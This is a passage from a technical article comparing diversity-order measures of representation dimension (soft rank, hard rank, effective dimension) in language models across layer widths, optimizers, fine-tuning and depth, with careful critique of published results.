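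Very frequent latents affect the count most at order 2. If 50 latents fire on an average token and 20 particular latents each fire on half of all tokens, each of those 20 accounts for 1% of the firings. Together they limit the order-2 count to 500, however large the dictionary is. Removing them would eliminate this limit but lower the order-0 count by only 20.

If such latents were artefacts of SAE training, there would be a good case for excluding them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. They took the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, removed their directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no frequent latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of less frequent latents did not have this effect.

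The frequent latents therefore reflect something in the network. Some track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, and one pair helps regulate how uncertain the model's predictions are. Excluding all frequent latents would raise the order-2 count by leaving out part of what the network represents. But many of them come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so counting both may count one property twice.

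## Wider layers: order 1 against order 2

The reversals in Bereska and colleagues' experiments remain hypothetical. For directions of variance, however, Jha and Reagen report both the soft rank (order 1) and the hard rank (order 2) of the same language models at different layer widths. About one in five comparisons between widths reverses when the order changes from 1 to 2, although noise makes many of these reversals doubtful.

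### Soft and hard rank at eight widths

A feed-forward layer receives a vector of *d* numbers for each token. It expands the vector to *D* numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to *d* numbers. The layer's width is *D*. Designers usually choose the width by rule of thumb. GPT-2 uses 4*d*, and the open LLaMA models use about 2.67*d*. The choice affects the model's size, because feed-forward layers can hold two thirds of a language model's parameters.

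Jha and Reagen trained LLaMA-style models on web text. Their base models had 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, with a *d* of 512 for the smallest and 768 for the other two. They trained each one at eight widths, from *d* to 8*d*. They calculated both ranks from the *D* activations after the nonlinear function. The table gives medians across each model's layers.

| Width | 70M soft | 70M hard | 130M soft | 130M hard | 250M soft | 250M hard |
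|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | 112 | 11 | 135 | 14 | 221 | 20 |
| 2*d* | 274 | 21 | 442 | 30 | 655 | 65 |
| 2.67*d* | 271 | 14 | 525 | 32 | 514 | 26 |
| 4*d* | 338 | 13 | 582 | 25 | 717 | 29 |
| 5*d* | 293 | 10 | 1,184 | 50 | 1,136 | 59 |
| 6*d* | 344 | 11 | 964 | 31 | 764 | 23 |
| 7*d* | 955 | 48 | 1,521 | 76 | 1,593 | 66 |
| 8*d* | 975 | 46 | 1,257 | 53 | 1,777 | 80 |

They then fitted a power law, in which the rank is proportional to *D*^β. With an exponent β of 1, doubling the width doubles the rank. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the width multiplies the rank by only 1.41. The fitted exponents, with 95% confidence intervals, are:

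| Base model | Soft rank | Fit (R²) | Hard rank | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.45 ± 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 130M | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.60 ± 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 250M | 0.87 ± 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.41 ± 0.67 | 0.27 |

Jha and Reagen conclude that soft rank grows almost in proportion to width while hard rank grows much more slowly. The hard-rank exponents are too uncertain to support this on their own. All three intervals include 1 (proportional growth), and two also include 0 (no growth).

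The difference between the two exponents is better supported, because much of the noise affects both ranks at once. In the 70M model, for instance, both ranks jump between 6*d* and 7*d*. Fitting a power law to the ratio of soft to hard rank removes this shared noise. Using the published medians, we get exponents for the ratio of about 0.44, 0.46 and 0.47 for the three models, with intervals of ±0.33, ±0.23 and ±0.33, none of which includes 0. The ratio is about 10 at width *d* in every model and between 21 and 24 at 8*d*.

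The evidence is weaker for Jha and Reagen's claim that hard rank "saturates early". In the 70M model, hard rank stays between 10 and 21 up to a width of 6*d*, then rises to 48 and 46 in the two widest versions, which is the opposite of early saturation. Without those two versions, its exponent would be −0.12 instead of 0.44. On a workshop poster about the same work, Jha and Reagen report no sharp bend in the growth of hard rank.

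### How weak directions raise only one rank

Suppose one direction holds 15% of a layer's variance and 500 weak directions share the other 85% equally. The soft rank (order 1) is 300 and the hard rank (order 2) is 42. If widening the layer increases the number of weak directions to 4,000 without changing their total share, the soft rank rises to 1,759, but the hard rank rises only to 44.

As with the earlier network B, the largest share caps the hard rank, here at 1/0.15², or 44.4, but not the soft rank. By the chain rule, multiplying the number of weak directions by 8 adds 0.85 × ln 8 to the entropy, which multiplies the soft rank by 8^0.85, or 5.9. If the weak directions' total share stays fixed, the soft rank grows in proportion to their number raised to the power of that share.

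Jha and Reagen call this pattern "tail-first growth" and describe the added directions as carrying little variance. Each direction does carry little, but together they can carry most of it. In a layer with a width of 6,144 and a soft rank of 1,777, the median for the widest 250M version, more than half of the variance must lie outside the 80 largest directions. If those 80 held half or more, the soft rank would be below 1,777 even with the variance spread evenly among the 80 and evenly among the rest. A low hard rank therefore does not mean that we can safely ignore the remaining directions.

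### Counts and fractions of the width

Researchers may care more about what fraction of its width a layer uses than about how many directions it uses. Jha and Reagen measure this fraction by subtracting 1 from the rank and dividing by *D* − 1, which gives a value from 0 to 1. In the 130M model, averaged over the last 1,000 training steps, the fraction scales with width with an exponent of +0.08 at order 1 and −0.34 at order 2. Wider layers therefore use a slightly larger fraction of their width by soft rank and a smaller fraction by hard rank.

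The medians show a similar pattern. As the width grows from *d* to 8*d*, the fraction rises from 17% to 20% at order 1 but falls from 1.7% to 0.8% at order 2. Whether the extra width seems wasted therefore depends on the order.

The rise at order 1 is uncertain, however. The interval for the 130M model's soft-rank exponent runs from 0.78 to 1.36, so the exponent of the fraction could be between about −0.22 and +0.36. The conference version of Jha and Reagen's paper gives slightly different values for the final training steps, +0.07 and −0.38. The sign also changes in only one of the three base models. In the 70M and 250M models, the fraction falls at both orders, with exponents of about −0.12 and −0.13 for soft rank and −0.54 and −0.58 for hard rank.

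Dividing the effective number of neurons by layer width can also reverse a comparison between networks at a single order. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes an experiment with networks of different widths that learn to add numbers modulo 31. As the first hidden layer grows from 32 to 2,048 neurons, the effective number of neurons rises from 30 to 332, but as a fraction of the layer's width it falls from 0.94 to 0.16.

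### Seventeen reversals in 84 pairs

Eight widths give 28 pairs for each base model, or 84 in total. In the published medians, the wider version has one rank higher and the other lower in 17 pairs (nine in the 70M model, three in the 130M model and five in the 250M model). One pair, *d* and 6*d* in the 70M model, has equal hard ranks. Of the remaining pairs, 60 have both ranks higher in the wider version and six have both lower.

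In every reversal, the wider version uses more directions by soft rank and fewer by hard rank. The largest reversal is in the 250M model, where tripling the width from 2*d* to 6*d* raises the soft rank by 17%, from 655 to 764, but lowers the hard rank by almost two thirds, from 65 to 23.

If we compare fractions of the width, the total number of reversals rises only slightly, to about 21, but the number in the 130M model rises from 3 to 12.

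The 130M and 250M models have layers of the same width at each multiple of *d*, so we can also compare them with each other. Their order reverses between soft rank and hard rank at 5*d* and 7*d*. At 5*d*, the 130M model has the higher soft rank (1,184 against 1,136) but the lower hard rank (50 against 59). At 7*d*, it has the lower soft rank (1,521 against 1,593) but the higher hard rank (76 against 66). We can infer little about the effect of model size from these reversals, because they go in opposite directions and the soft ranks differ by less than 5% at both widths.

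### How far to trust the reversals

The count of 17 is a calculation from rounded medians, not a statistical test. The pairs are not independent, because each version appears in seven of them. In the 70M model, the version with width 2.67*d* is involved in three reversals, so one unusual training run could produce several. The published error bars show how much the ranks vary between layers, not how much they would vary across repeated training runs.

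Many of the gaps are small. The larger value is at least 20% above the smaller at both orders in only four of the 17 reversals. Three are in the 70M model (2*d* against 4*d*, 2*d* against 6*d*, and 2.67*d* against 6*d*) and one is in the 130M model (2*d* against 4*d*). The dramatic case in the 250M model falls short because its soft ranks differ by only 17%.

Hard rank can also be sensitive to the choice of tokens. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) calculated the ranks of a GPT-2 model from subsets of a batch. Using half the tokens instead of all of them changed the hard rank after the nonlinear function by 30%. The LLaMA measurements use every token in a batch, but another batch could give somewhat different values. In 11 of the 17 reversals, the larger hard rank exceeds the smaller by less than 30%.

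Taking medians can even create a reversal that no individual layer shows, because the median soft rank and the median hard rank may come from different layers. Here is an invented example with two networks of three layers each:

| | First network, soft | First network, hard | Second network, soft | Second network, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 50 | 5 | 40 | 4 |
| Layer 2 | 100 | 30 | 90 | 29 |
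| Layer 3 | 150 | 10 | 160 | 20 |
| Median | **100** | 10 | 90 | **20** |

The first network has higher ranks at both orders in layers 1 and 2, and the second has higher ranks at both orders in layer 3. Within each layer, the networks are therefore in the same order of rank whether order 1 or order 2 is used, but their order by median rank reverses. Researchers would need the ranks of individual layers from several training runs to establish which reversals are real.

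In every reversal, the wider version has a higher soft rank and a lower hard rank. If the reversals were only noise, we would expect some to go the other way. Their shared direction is stronger evidence than their number, and it fits the growing ratio of soft to hard rank.

### Combining the two ranks

Jha and Reagen warn that either rank can mislead on its own, and they combine the two in a harmonic mean. They take the harmonic mean of the two fractions of the width and convert the result back into a number of directions, which they call the effective dimension. If *R*₁ is the soft rank and *R*₂ the hard rank, the effective dimension is

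1 + 2(*R*₁ − 1)(*R*₂ − 1) / ((*R*₁ − 1) + (*R*₂ − 1))

They choose the harmonic mean because it is low whenever either rank is low. It gives a single ranking, which mostly follows the hard rank. The harmonic mean of two numbers is always less than twice the smaller one, and close to twice it when the other is much larger, so the effective dimension is always less than twice the hard rank. For the 250M model, the effective dimension falls from 117 at 2*d* to 44 at 6*d*, even though the soft rank rises. In 16 of the 17 reversals, the published effective dimension puts the two versions in the same order as the hard rank. The exception is in the 130M model, where the hard ranks are 32 and 31.

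That exception also contradicts their statement that the effective dimension increases only when both ranks improve. The effective dimension rises from 56 to 58 between 2.67*d* and 6*d*, while the hard rank falls. A harmonic mean of two numbers rises whenever one of them rises and the other stays the same.

Very different layers can also have the same effective dimension. A layer with 51 equally used directions has a soft rank, a hard rank and an effective dimension of 51, but the effective dimension is also 51 for a layer with a soft rank of 651 and a hard rank of 27. Reporting both ranks would distinguish these layers.

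Jha and Reagen use the effective dimension to argue that widening a layer brings smaller returns beyond about 2.67*d* to 4*d*, but their medians do not show this. The effective dimension is highest at 7*d* in the 70M and 130M models and at 8*d* in the 250M model. In the 70M model, it rises from 24 at 4*d* to 90 at 7*d*.

It can also fall while the model improves. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. For the 70M model at three widths, the figures are:

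| Width | Perplexity | Soft rank | Hard rank | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.67*d* | 34.2 | 271 | 14 | 26 |
| 4*d* | 32.4 | 338 | 13 | 24 |
| 6*d* | 31.1 | 344 | 11 | 21 |

Soft rank rises as the predictions improve, while the other two measures fall. This is a reason not to treat a falling effective dimension as a sign that the extra width is useless. It doesn't prove that soft rank is the better measure, since wider versions have more parameters and would probably predict better anyway.

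### Where the normalisation goes

The gap between the two ranks may also depend on where a network applies LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token's vector. The models above use Pre-LN, which normalises the input to each block of the network. Post-LN normalises after each block instead, and Mix-LN uses Post-LN in some layers and Pre-LN in the rest. Jha and Reagen fitted exponents for all three:

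| Base model | Rank | Pre-LN | Post-LN | Mix-LN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | soft | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.71 ± 0.27 | 0.97 ± 0.48 |
| 70M | hard | 0.45 ± 0.78 | 0.56 ± 0.36 | 0.59 ± 0.67 |
| 130M | soft | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 0.82 ± 0.37 | 1.10 ± 0.48 |
| 130M | hard | 0.60 ± 0.41 | 0.52 ± 0.29 | 0.63 ± 0.48 |
| 250M | soft | 0.87 ± 0.35 | unstable | 0.99 ± 0.26 |
| 250M | hard | 0.41 ± 0.67 | unstable | 0.57 ± 0.32 |

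In the 70M model, soft rank grows faster with width under Pre-LN than under Post-LN, but hard rank grows faster under Post-LN. Which design appears to make better use of extra width therefore depends on the order. In the 130M model, Pre-LN has the higher exponent at both orders. Jha and Reagen favour Mix-LN because its hard-rank exponents are the highest in every model, but the intervals overlap so widely that these differences could be noise.

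The choice of order hardly matters when a network fails badly enough. With Post-LN, the 250M model became unstable at 2.67*d* and above. Almost all of the variance collapsed into one or two directions, and perplexity at 2.67*d* rose to 1,428, compared with 24.5 for Pre-LN. Normalising the weights of the feed-forward layers prevented the collapse and reduced perplexity to 25.1.

Hard rank does not always grow slowly with width, either. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen report the hard rank of a 125M-parameter GPT-2 model, trained on Python code, at eight widths. With Pre-LN, it rises from 292 at a width of 768 to 1,822 at 6,144, an exponent of about 0.88. The 130M LLaMA-style model has much lower hard ranks at those two widths, 14 and 53. In GPT-2 with Mix-LN, hard rank shows no clear growth and stays between 137 and 278. With Post-LN, it is 95 at the smallest width and 71 at the largest.

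The GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models differ in their training text and nonlinear function, among other things, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) found that changing the training algorithm alone can also widen or narrow the gap between the soft-rank and hard-rank exponents.

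## Optimizers and longer training

The width experiments kept the optimizer fixed. An optimizer is the rule for changing a network's weights based on its errors on each batch of training data. AdamW sets the step size of each weight separately. Muon makes the update to a weight matrix equally strong in every direction. NorMuon does the same but also evens out the size of the updates across neurons. Dion works like Muon but updates only a limited number of directions at each step.

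*Dion* (2025) makes the number of directions updated at each step adjustable, and whatever an update leaves out carries over to later steps. Dion 1/2 updates half of the possible directions, and Dion 1/16 updates a sixteenth.

In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2-style models with these optimizers on the same web text. The base models had 160 and 350 million parameters. Layer widths ran from *d* to 8*d* for the smaller model and from *d* to 4*d* for the larger. They trained each combination of optimizer and width only once, so some of the differences below could come from the random seed. Both models are also small by current standards.

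### Before the nonlinearity

For the 350M models with a width of 4*d*, Jha and Reagen calculated the number of variance directions before and after each layer's nonlinearity at orders 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5, then took medians over the 24 layers. Before the nonlinearity, the ranking was the same at all six orders: NorMuon, Muon, Dion 1/2, Dion 1/16, AdamW.

| Optimizer | Perplexity | Order 1, before | Order 2, before | Order 2, after |
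|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorMuon | **22.8** | **411** | **177** | 811 |
| Muon | 23.0 | 389 | 165 | 864 |
| Dion 1/2 | 23.3 | 344 | 148 | **989** |
| Dion 1/16 | 24.9 | 238 | 85 | 799 |
| AdamW | 28.4 | 126 | 28 | 547 |

Most of these gaps are too large for the choice of order to matter. AdamW's count is less than a third of NorMuon's at order 1 and less than a sixth at order 2. Only Muon and NorMuon are close, with counts that differ by 6% at order 1 and 8% at order 2.

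Order 0 would not distinguish the optimizers. Before the nonlinearity, the layer's 4,096 activations are a linear function of its 1,024 inputs, so they can vary along at most 1,024 directions. The count would be 1,024 for every optimizer unless some of the weights were exactly redundant.

The ranking before the nonlinearity also matches the ranking by perplexity. After the nonlinearity, Dion 1/2 has the highest order-2 count but only the third-best perplexity, so the two rankings differ.

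### After the nonlinearity

The nonlinear function in these models sets negative numbers to zero and squares positive ones, which can add directions. For example, suppose an input *x* is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and two neurons receive *x* and −*x*. Before the nonlinearity, their activations are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1), which lie on one line, so the count is 1 at every order. Afterwards, they are (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which do not lie on one line. The variance shares of the two directions are 0.75 and 0.25, so the count is 1.75 at order 1 and 1.6 at order 2.

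In the trained models, the nonlinearity raised the order-2 count for every optimizer and changed the ranking. Dion 1/2 had the highest count at every tested order from 1 upward. Below it, the ranking depended on the order:

| Optimizer | Order 2 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | **864** | 217 |
| NorMuon | 811 | 199 |
| Dion 1/16 | 799 | **222** |

Dion 1/16 has a lower count than Muon and NorMuon at order 2 but a higher count than both at order 5. Doubling a direction's share of the variance multiplies its term in the sum by 4 at order 2 and by 32 at order 5, so the order-5 count depends mostly on the few strongest directions. The reversal suggests that variance is less concentrated in those directions with Dion 1/16 than with the other two optimizers.

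The margins are small, however. At order 5, Dion 1/16 leads Muon by 2% (221.7 against 217.3). It leads NorMuon by 12%, but NorMuon led by less than 2% at order 2. Another random seed could remove either reversal. The reversals may also be an artefact of taking medians, as in the width comparisons.

Jha and Reagen present this case as a reversal that a single rank measure would hide. That is true of the published medians, but the nonlinearity makes a much larger difference. At order 5, Dion 1/16 had a count of 32 before the nonlinearity, less than half of Muon's 68, and matched Muon only afterwards.

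The size of the nonlinearity's effect also depends on the order. In the median AdamW layer, the nonlinearity multiplied the count by 22.6 at order 1 and by 51.9 at order 2. For NorMuon, the factors were 5.2 and 4.3. Jha and Reagen interpret AdamW's large gain as a repair, because its activations enter the nonlinearity with most of their variance in a few directions and still have the lowest order-2 count afterwards. However, AdamW's median order-2 count rose by a factor of only 19.5, from 28 to 547, so the gain must vary greatly between layers, and 51.9 is not typical of the whole network.

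### Frequent and rare tokens

Jha and Reagen also divided the tokens into three groups, each covering about a third of the text. The frequent group contains 30 different tokens, the middle group 1,215 and the rare group 49,059. For each group, they calculated the ranks after the nonlinearity in the 160M models and fitted the exponent with which the ranks grow as the layer widens.

| Tokens | AdamW, order 1 | Muon, order 1 | Gain | AdamW, order 2 | Muon, order 2 | Gain |
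|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.44 | 0.88 | **0.44** | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.89 | **0.44** | 0.24 | 0.93 | **0.69** |
| Rare | 0.62 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.02 | 0.58 |

Jha and Reagen conclude that switching from AdamW to Muon helps most with the middle group. This holds at order 2, where the middle group's gain is twice that of the frequent group, but at order 1 the gains are almost equal across the three groups. The order-2 fits are also poor for some groups. For AdamW on the middle group, width explains only 36% of the variance.

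For rare tokens, Dion 1/16 has a higher exponent than AdamW at order 1 (0.72 ± 0.03 against 0.62 ± 0.10) but a lower one at order 2 (0.40 ± 0.04 against 0.44 ± 0.31). AdamW's order-2 interval is so wide that this reversal could easily be noise.

Changing AdamW's learning rate, which scales the size of every step, produces a similar reversal. For rare tokens, the exponent at order 1 is 0.70 with a rate of 0.001 and 0.62 with a rate of 0.003. At order 2, the exponents are 0.32 and 0.44, respectively. The lower rate therefore seems to use extra width better at order 1 and worse at order 2, although these order-2 fits are loose too.

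The gap between AdamW and Muon is more robust. Jha and Reagen tried three learning rates with each optimizer. For rare tokens, Muon's lowest exponent was higher than AdamW's highest at both orders (0.91 against 0.70 at order 1, and 0.80 against 0.44 at order 2).

Reducing the number of directions that Dion updates also lowers the rare-token exponent at both orders, but more at order 2. Going from Dion 1/2 to Dion 1/16 lowers the exponent from 0.95 to 0.72 at order 1 and from 0.88 to 0.40 at order 2. A researcher who looked only at order 1 would see a drop of about a quarter and miss that the exponent falls by more than half at order 2.

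In the 350M models trained with Muon, hard rank grows faster with width than soft rank, the reverse of the pattern in the LLaMA-style models. The exponent over all tokens is about 1.05 for soft rank (order 1) and 1.21 for hard rank (order 2). This fit uses only four widths, but it suggests that the optimizer can determine which rank grows faster.

### Twice as many training steps

To test whether AdamW only needed more time, Jha and Reagen trained the 160M models with it for 12,000 steps instead of 6,000. The width exponents over all tokens were:

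| Training | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 6,000 steps | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| AdamW, 12,000 steps | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Dion 1/16, 6,000 steps | **0.74** | **0.50** |

After 6,000 steps, doubling the width multiplies the fitted count by 1.58 at order 1 and by 1.22 at order 2. After 12,000 steps, the factors are 1.49 and 1.02. With longer training, doubling the width therefore seems to add almost no directions at order 2, but it still adds nearly 50% more at order 1.

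These figures make the fall at order 2 look more certain than it is. Width explains 34% of the variance after 6,000 steps and 1% after 12,000. With eight widths, the 6,000-step fit implies a 95% interval of about 0.29 ± 0.40, which includes 0.03. The intervals at order 1 also overlap.

The hard ranks for rare tokens during the longer run give more direct evidence:

| Width | 4,000 steps | 8,000 steps | 12,000 steps | Change from 4,000 to 12,000 |
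|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | 196 | 207 | 179 | −9% |
| 2*d* | 265 | 277 | 185 | −30% |
| 4*d* | **416** | **404** | **365** | −12% |
| 8*d* | 394 | 228 | 246 | −38% |

The widest network lost the most hard rank, and at 8,000 steps its hard rank was lower than that of the network a quarter as wide. Jha and Reagen say that wider networks lose hard rank faster, but the loss does not increase steadily with width: the 2*d* network lost a larger fraction than the 4*d* network. Predictions improved at every width over the same period. The 8*d* network's perplexity was 32.4 after the 6,000-step run and 28.3 after the 12,000-step run.

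AdamW after 12,000 steps has almost the same perplexity as Dion 1/16 after 6,000. The two differ by less than 4% at every width, and AdamW is slightly better at seven of the eight. Yet Dion 1/16 has the higher exponent at both orders, by 0.16 at order 1 and 0.47 at order 2. Networks that predict equally well can therefore differ in how their ranks grow with width, and the difference looks about three times as large at order 2. (The networks trained with AdamW had seen twice as much text, so the comparison holds perplexity equal but not training.)

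Longer training also removes the earlier reversal for rare tokens. AdamW's order-2 exponent falls from 0.44 to 0.18, well below Dion 1/16's 0.40, and Dion 1/16 then leads at both orders.

### Following both orders through pretraining

In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen recorded the order-2 count and the entropy of the variance shares (the logarithm of the order-1 count) throughout the training of GPT-2 models. Before the nonlinearity, both rose as the loss on held-out text fell, with correlations of −0.97 or stronger at all eight widths. After the nonlinearity, the correlations were between −0.84 and −0.87 for entropy and between −0.85 and −0.95 for the order-2 count. The choice of order therefore made little difference within a training run. As with grokking, though, correlations within a single run are weak evidence that the counts and the loss are connected.

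Comparing finished models of different widths is a harder test, and the two orders sometimes disagree on it. In models with the GeGLU nonlinearity, the correlation with perplexity was −0.57 for entropy and −0.94 for the order-2 count, both measured after the nonlinearity. In models with ReLU and no LayerNorm, the correlations were 0.03 for entropy and −0.55 for the order-2 count, both measured before the nonlinearity. Each correlation is based on only eight widths, too few to statistically distinguish −0.55 from zero. Taking the logarithm for one measure and not the other could also explain part of the difference.

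A higher count is not a reliable sign of a better model. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined the effective rank of the matrix that converts a model's final vectors into predictions. Models with higher effective rank generally had lower loss, but many with high effective rank still performed poorly.

A count may also rise and fall during training while the loss improves almost steadily. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* followed the order-1 count of the last layer's output in two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. It identifies a warm-up phase, a phase in which the representation spreads out and a phase in which it contracts. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a matching pattern in Pythia-1.4B, where another measure of dimension falls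 sharply, recovers and falls again late in training. Even at a fixed order, longer training can therefore appear to increase or decrease the number of directions, depending on which two points in training a researcher compares.

### Fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, counted the directions in the resulting weight changes rather than in the activations. He fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on several kinds of text and expressed each count as a fraction of its maximum.

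| Model and training data | Effective rank | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, instructions | **0.755** | 0.145 | 0.025 |
| SmolLM2, Python code | 0.751 | **0.183** | **0.034** |
| Qwen2.5, instructions | 0.816 | **0.381** | **0.097** |
| Qwen2.5, Python code | **0.817** | 0.374 | 0.094 |

In SmolLM2, training on instructions gives a higher effective rank than training on code, but lower counts at orders 2 and infinity. In Qwen2.5, training on code gives the higher effective rank and the lower counts. Both reversals are weak because the effective ranks are nearly tied in each model. They also can't be attributed to the order alone, because this effective rank uses singular values and the other two counts use their squares. Orders 2 and infinity use the same shares, and the ranking of all six Qwen2.5 updates that Altaf compares is the same at both orders.

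The choice of measure matters more when comparing an update with random noise. For Qwen2.5 trained on instructions, the update's count is lower than that of a random matrix of the same shape by 12% using effective rank, about 50% at order 2 and 78% at order infinity. Altaf first counted all but the weakest directions, found that the update was within 3% of noise, and concluded that fine-tuning changes the weights almost at random. Using the other measures, he then found that the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

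## Comparing layers within one network

Researchers also use feature counts to compare the layers of a single network. Two common conclusions about language models are that the middle layers compress their input into few directions and that the early layers hold the most features. Both conclusions can depend on the diversity order, especially if one direction in a layer is much stronger than the rest.

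### One strong direction

As in network B, one direction with a share *s* of the variance limits the order-2 count to at most 1/*s*², however many other directions there are. If *s* is the largest share, the count is also at least 1/*s*, which is the count at order infinity. For example, if a layer's strongest direction has half of the variance, its order-2 count is between 2 and 4.

Suppose layer X has one direction with a share of 0.7 and 700 equal directions that split the remaining 0.3, while layer Y has five equal directions.

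| Layer | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | **701** | **13.1** | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | **5** | **5** |

X's small directions account for 2.33 of its entropy of 2.58, but only 0.0001 of its sum of squares of 0.4901. The diversity profiles of X and Y cross at an order of about 1.2. A researcher looking for the more compressed layer would choose Y at order 1 and X at order 2.

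The possible gap between the orders shrinks as the strongest direction takes over. If there are *n* other directions, the order-1 count is highest when they are all equal, and its logarithm is then

−*s* ln *s* − (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *s*) + (1 − *s*) ln *n*

With 1,000 other directions, this gives:

| Share of the strongest direction | Highest order-1 count | Highest order-2 count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 4.0 |
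| 0.7 | 14.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

A layer with a share of 0.99 in one direction looks compressed at both orders. A reversal can happen much more easily at a share of 0.5, because the order-1 count can then be anywhere from 2 to 63.

### Massive activations

Many language models have layers with such a direction, and it often comes from a single token. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied the residual stream of models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output. In the middle layers, the vector of the first token, which marks the beginning of the text, typically becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times as long as before. Such extreme values are called massive activations.

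At the same layers, many attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) direct most of their attention to the first token, which makes it an attention sink. The entropy of the shares also drops sharply there, which researchers call a compression valley.

The drop follows from the geometry. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token's vector and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The first token's own direction captures all of *M*, and the strongest direction must capture at least as much. Its share is therefore at least *M*/(*M* + *R*), and higher if the other vectors partly point the same way. (These shares come from squared singular values without subtracting the mean.)

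If the first vector is 100 times as long as each of 1,000 others, then in units of one ordinary vector's squared length, *M* is 10,000 and *R* is 1,000. The strongest direction then has a share of at least 0.91, and the order-2 count is at most 1.21. With 10,000 other tokens, the guaranteed share falls to 0.5 and the upper limit on the count rises to 4. A reversal is therefore possible in a long prompt even if the same massive activation produces a deep valley in a short one.

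Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the strongest direction's share exceeded 0.9 in the middle layers. With 1,000 other directions, a share that high puts the count below 2.8 at order 1 and below 1.24 at order 2. If the surrounding layers have counts of 3 or more, the valley should appear at both orders. It would disappear at order 0, because making one vector longer doesn't remove any directions.

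To test whether massive activations cause the valley, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward layer of LLaMA3 8B adds to the first token's vector. The normalised entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. Most of this valley depends on one token, so it is weak evidence that the other tokens use few directions. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of single layers did best at 25% to 75% of the network's depth, where compression was strongest, so a low count does not mean that a layer has little usable information.

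The valley would usually be shallower if researchers used the singular values without squaring them, as the original RankMe does.

Differences in vector length can produce a dominant direction even without the first token. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) analyses the vector of the last token in each prompt at four layers of a language model:

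| Layer | Variance in the two strongest directions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5% |
| 12 | **94.3%** |
| 18 | 74.4% |
| 33 | 52.4% |

At layer 12, one direction accounts for 92.2% of the variance, so the order-2 count is at most 1.18. In the other three layers, no direction can account for more than 74.4%, so their order-2 counts are at least 1.34. Layer 12 also has the lowest order-1 count. That count would be at most 2.3 even if 5,000 weak directions split the remaining variance, while the other layers' order-1 counts must be at least 2.8.

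But the strong direction at layer 12 correlates almost perfectly with the length of the vectors (*r* = 0.99995). Rescaling all vectors to the same length reduces its share to 26.1%, so the order-2 count is between 3.8 and 14.7. Whether layer 12 would still have the lowest count depends on how the same rescaling changes the other layers.

### Published depth profiles

A depth profile shows how a count changes from the first layer of a network to the last. Most of the profiles below use only one order. At order 1, *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared several types of language model, and *Surfing the Activation Wave* (Goel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) examined two newer models. At order 2, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured small models that Oskin had trained himself, and *In Machina N400* (2025) studied how the language model Phi-2 responds to nonsensical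 sentences.

| Source | Network | Order | Depth profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | Pythia-410M | 1 | strong dip in the middle |
| Skean and colleagues | BERT | 1 | high throughout |
| Skean and colleagues | Mamba 370M | 1 | flatter than Pythia |
| Goel and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | high at first, sharp drop, peak around layer 27 |
| Goel and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 1 | high, low, high, with a peak at layer 28 |
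| Bereska and colleagues | Pythia-70M (latents) | 1 | early peak, dip, partial recovery |
| Oskin | 12-layer GPT-2-style model | 2 | about 10 in the middle, 70 or more at the end |
| *In Machina N400* | Phi-2 | 2 | bottleneck at layer 12 of 32 |

Dips in the middle layers appear at both orders, but in different networks, so the table can't show whether changing the order would move or remove them. Skean and colleagues define their matrix-based entropy for every positive order and typically use order 1 "for simplicity". They attribute the dip to training a model to predict the next item in a sequence. BERT, which is trained to predict missing words from the words on both sides, has no strong dip, while an image model trained to predict the next patch does.

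Skean and colleagues also state that Roy and Vetterli's effective rank is never higher than the exponential of the matrix-based entropy. If effective rank uses the singular values of the activations, as in the original definition, it is never lower. In the earlier two-neuron layer, the effective rank is 1.75 and the exponential of the entropy is 1.38.

A profile can have a clear shape even when every layer has a very low count. Goel and colleagues report an entropy of 0.469 at the peak in Qwen3-4B and 0.044 at the last layer. If these are natural logarithms, the order-1 counts are 1.6 and 1.04, and the strongest direction must have at least 63% of the total even at the peak. The profile may therefore mostly follow the strength of one direction.

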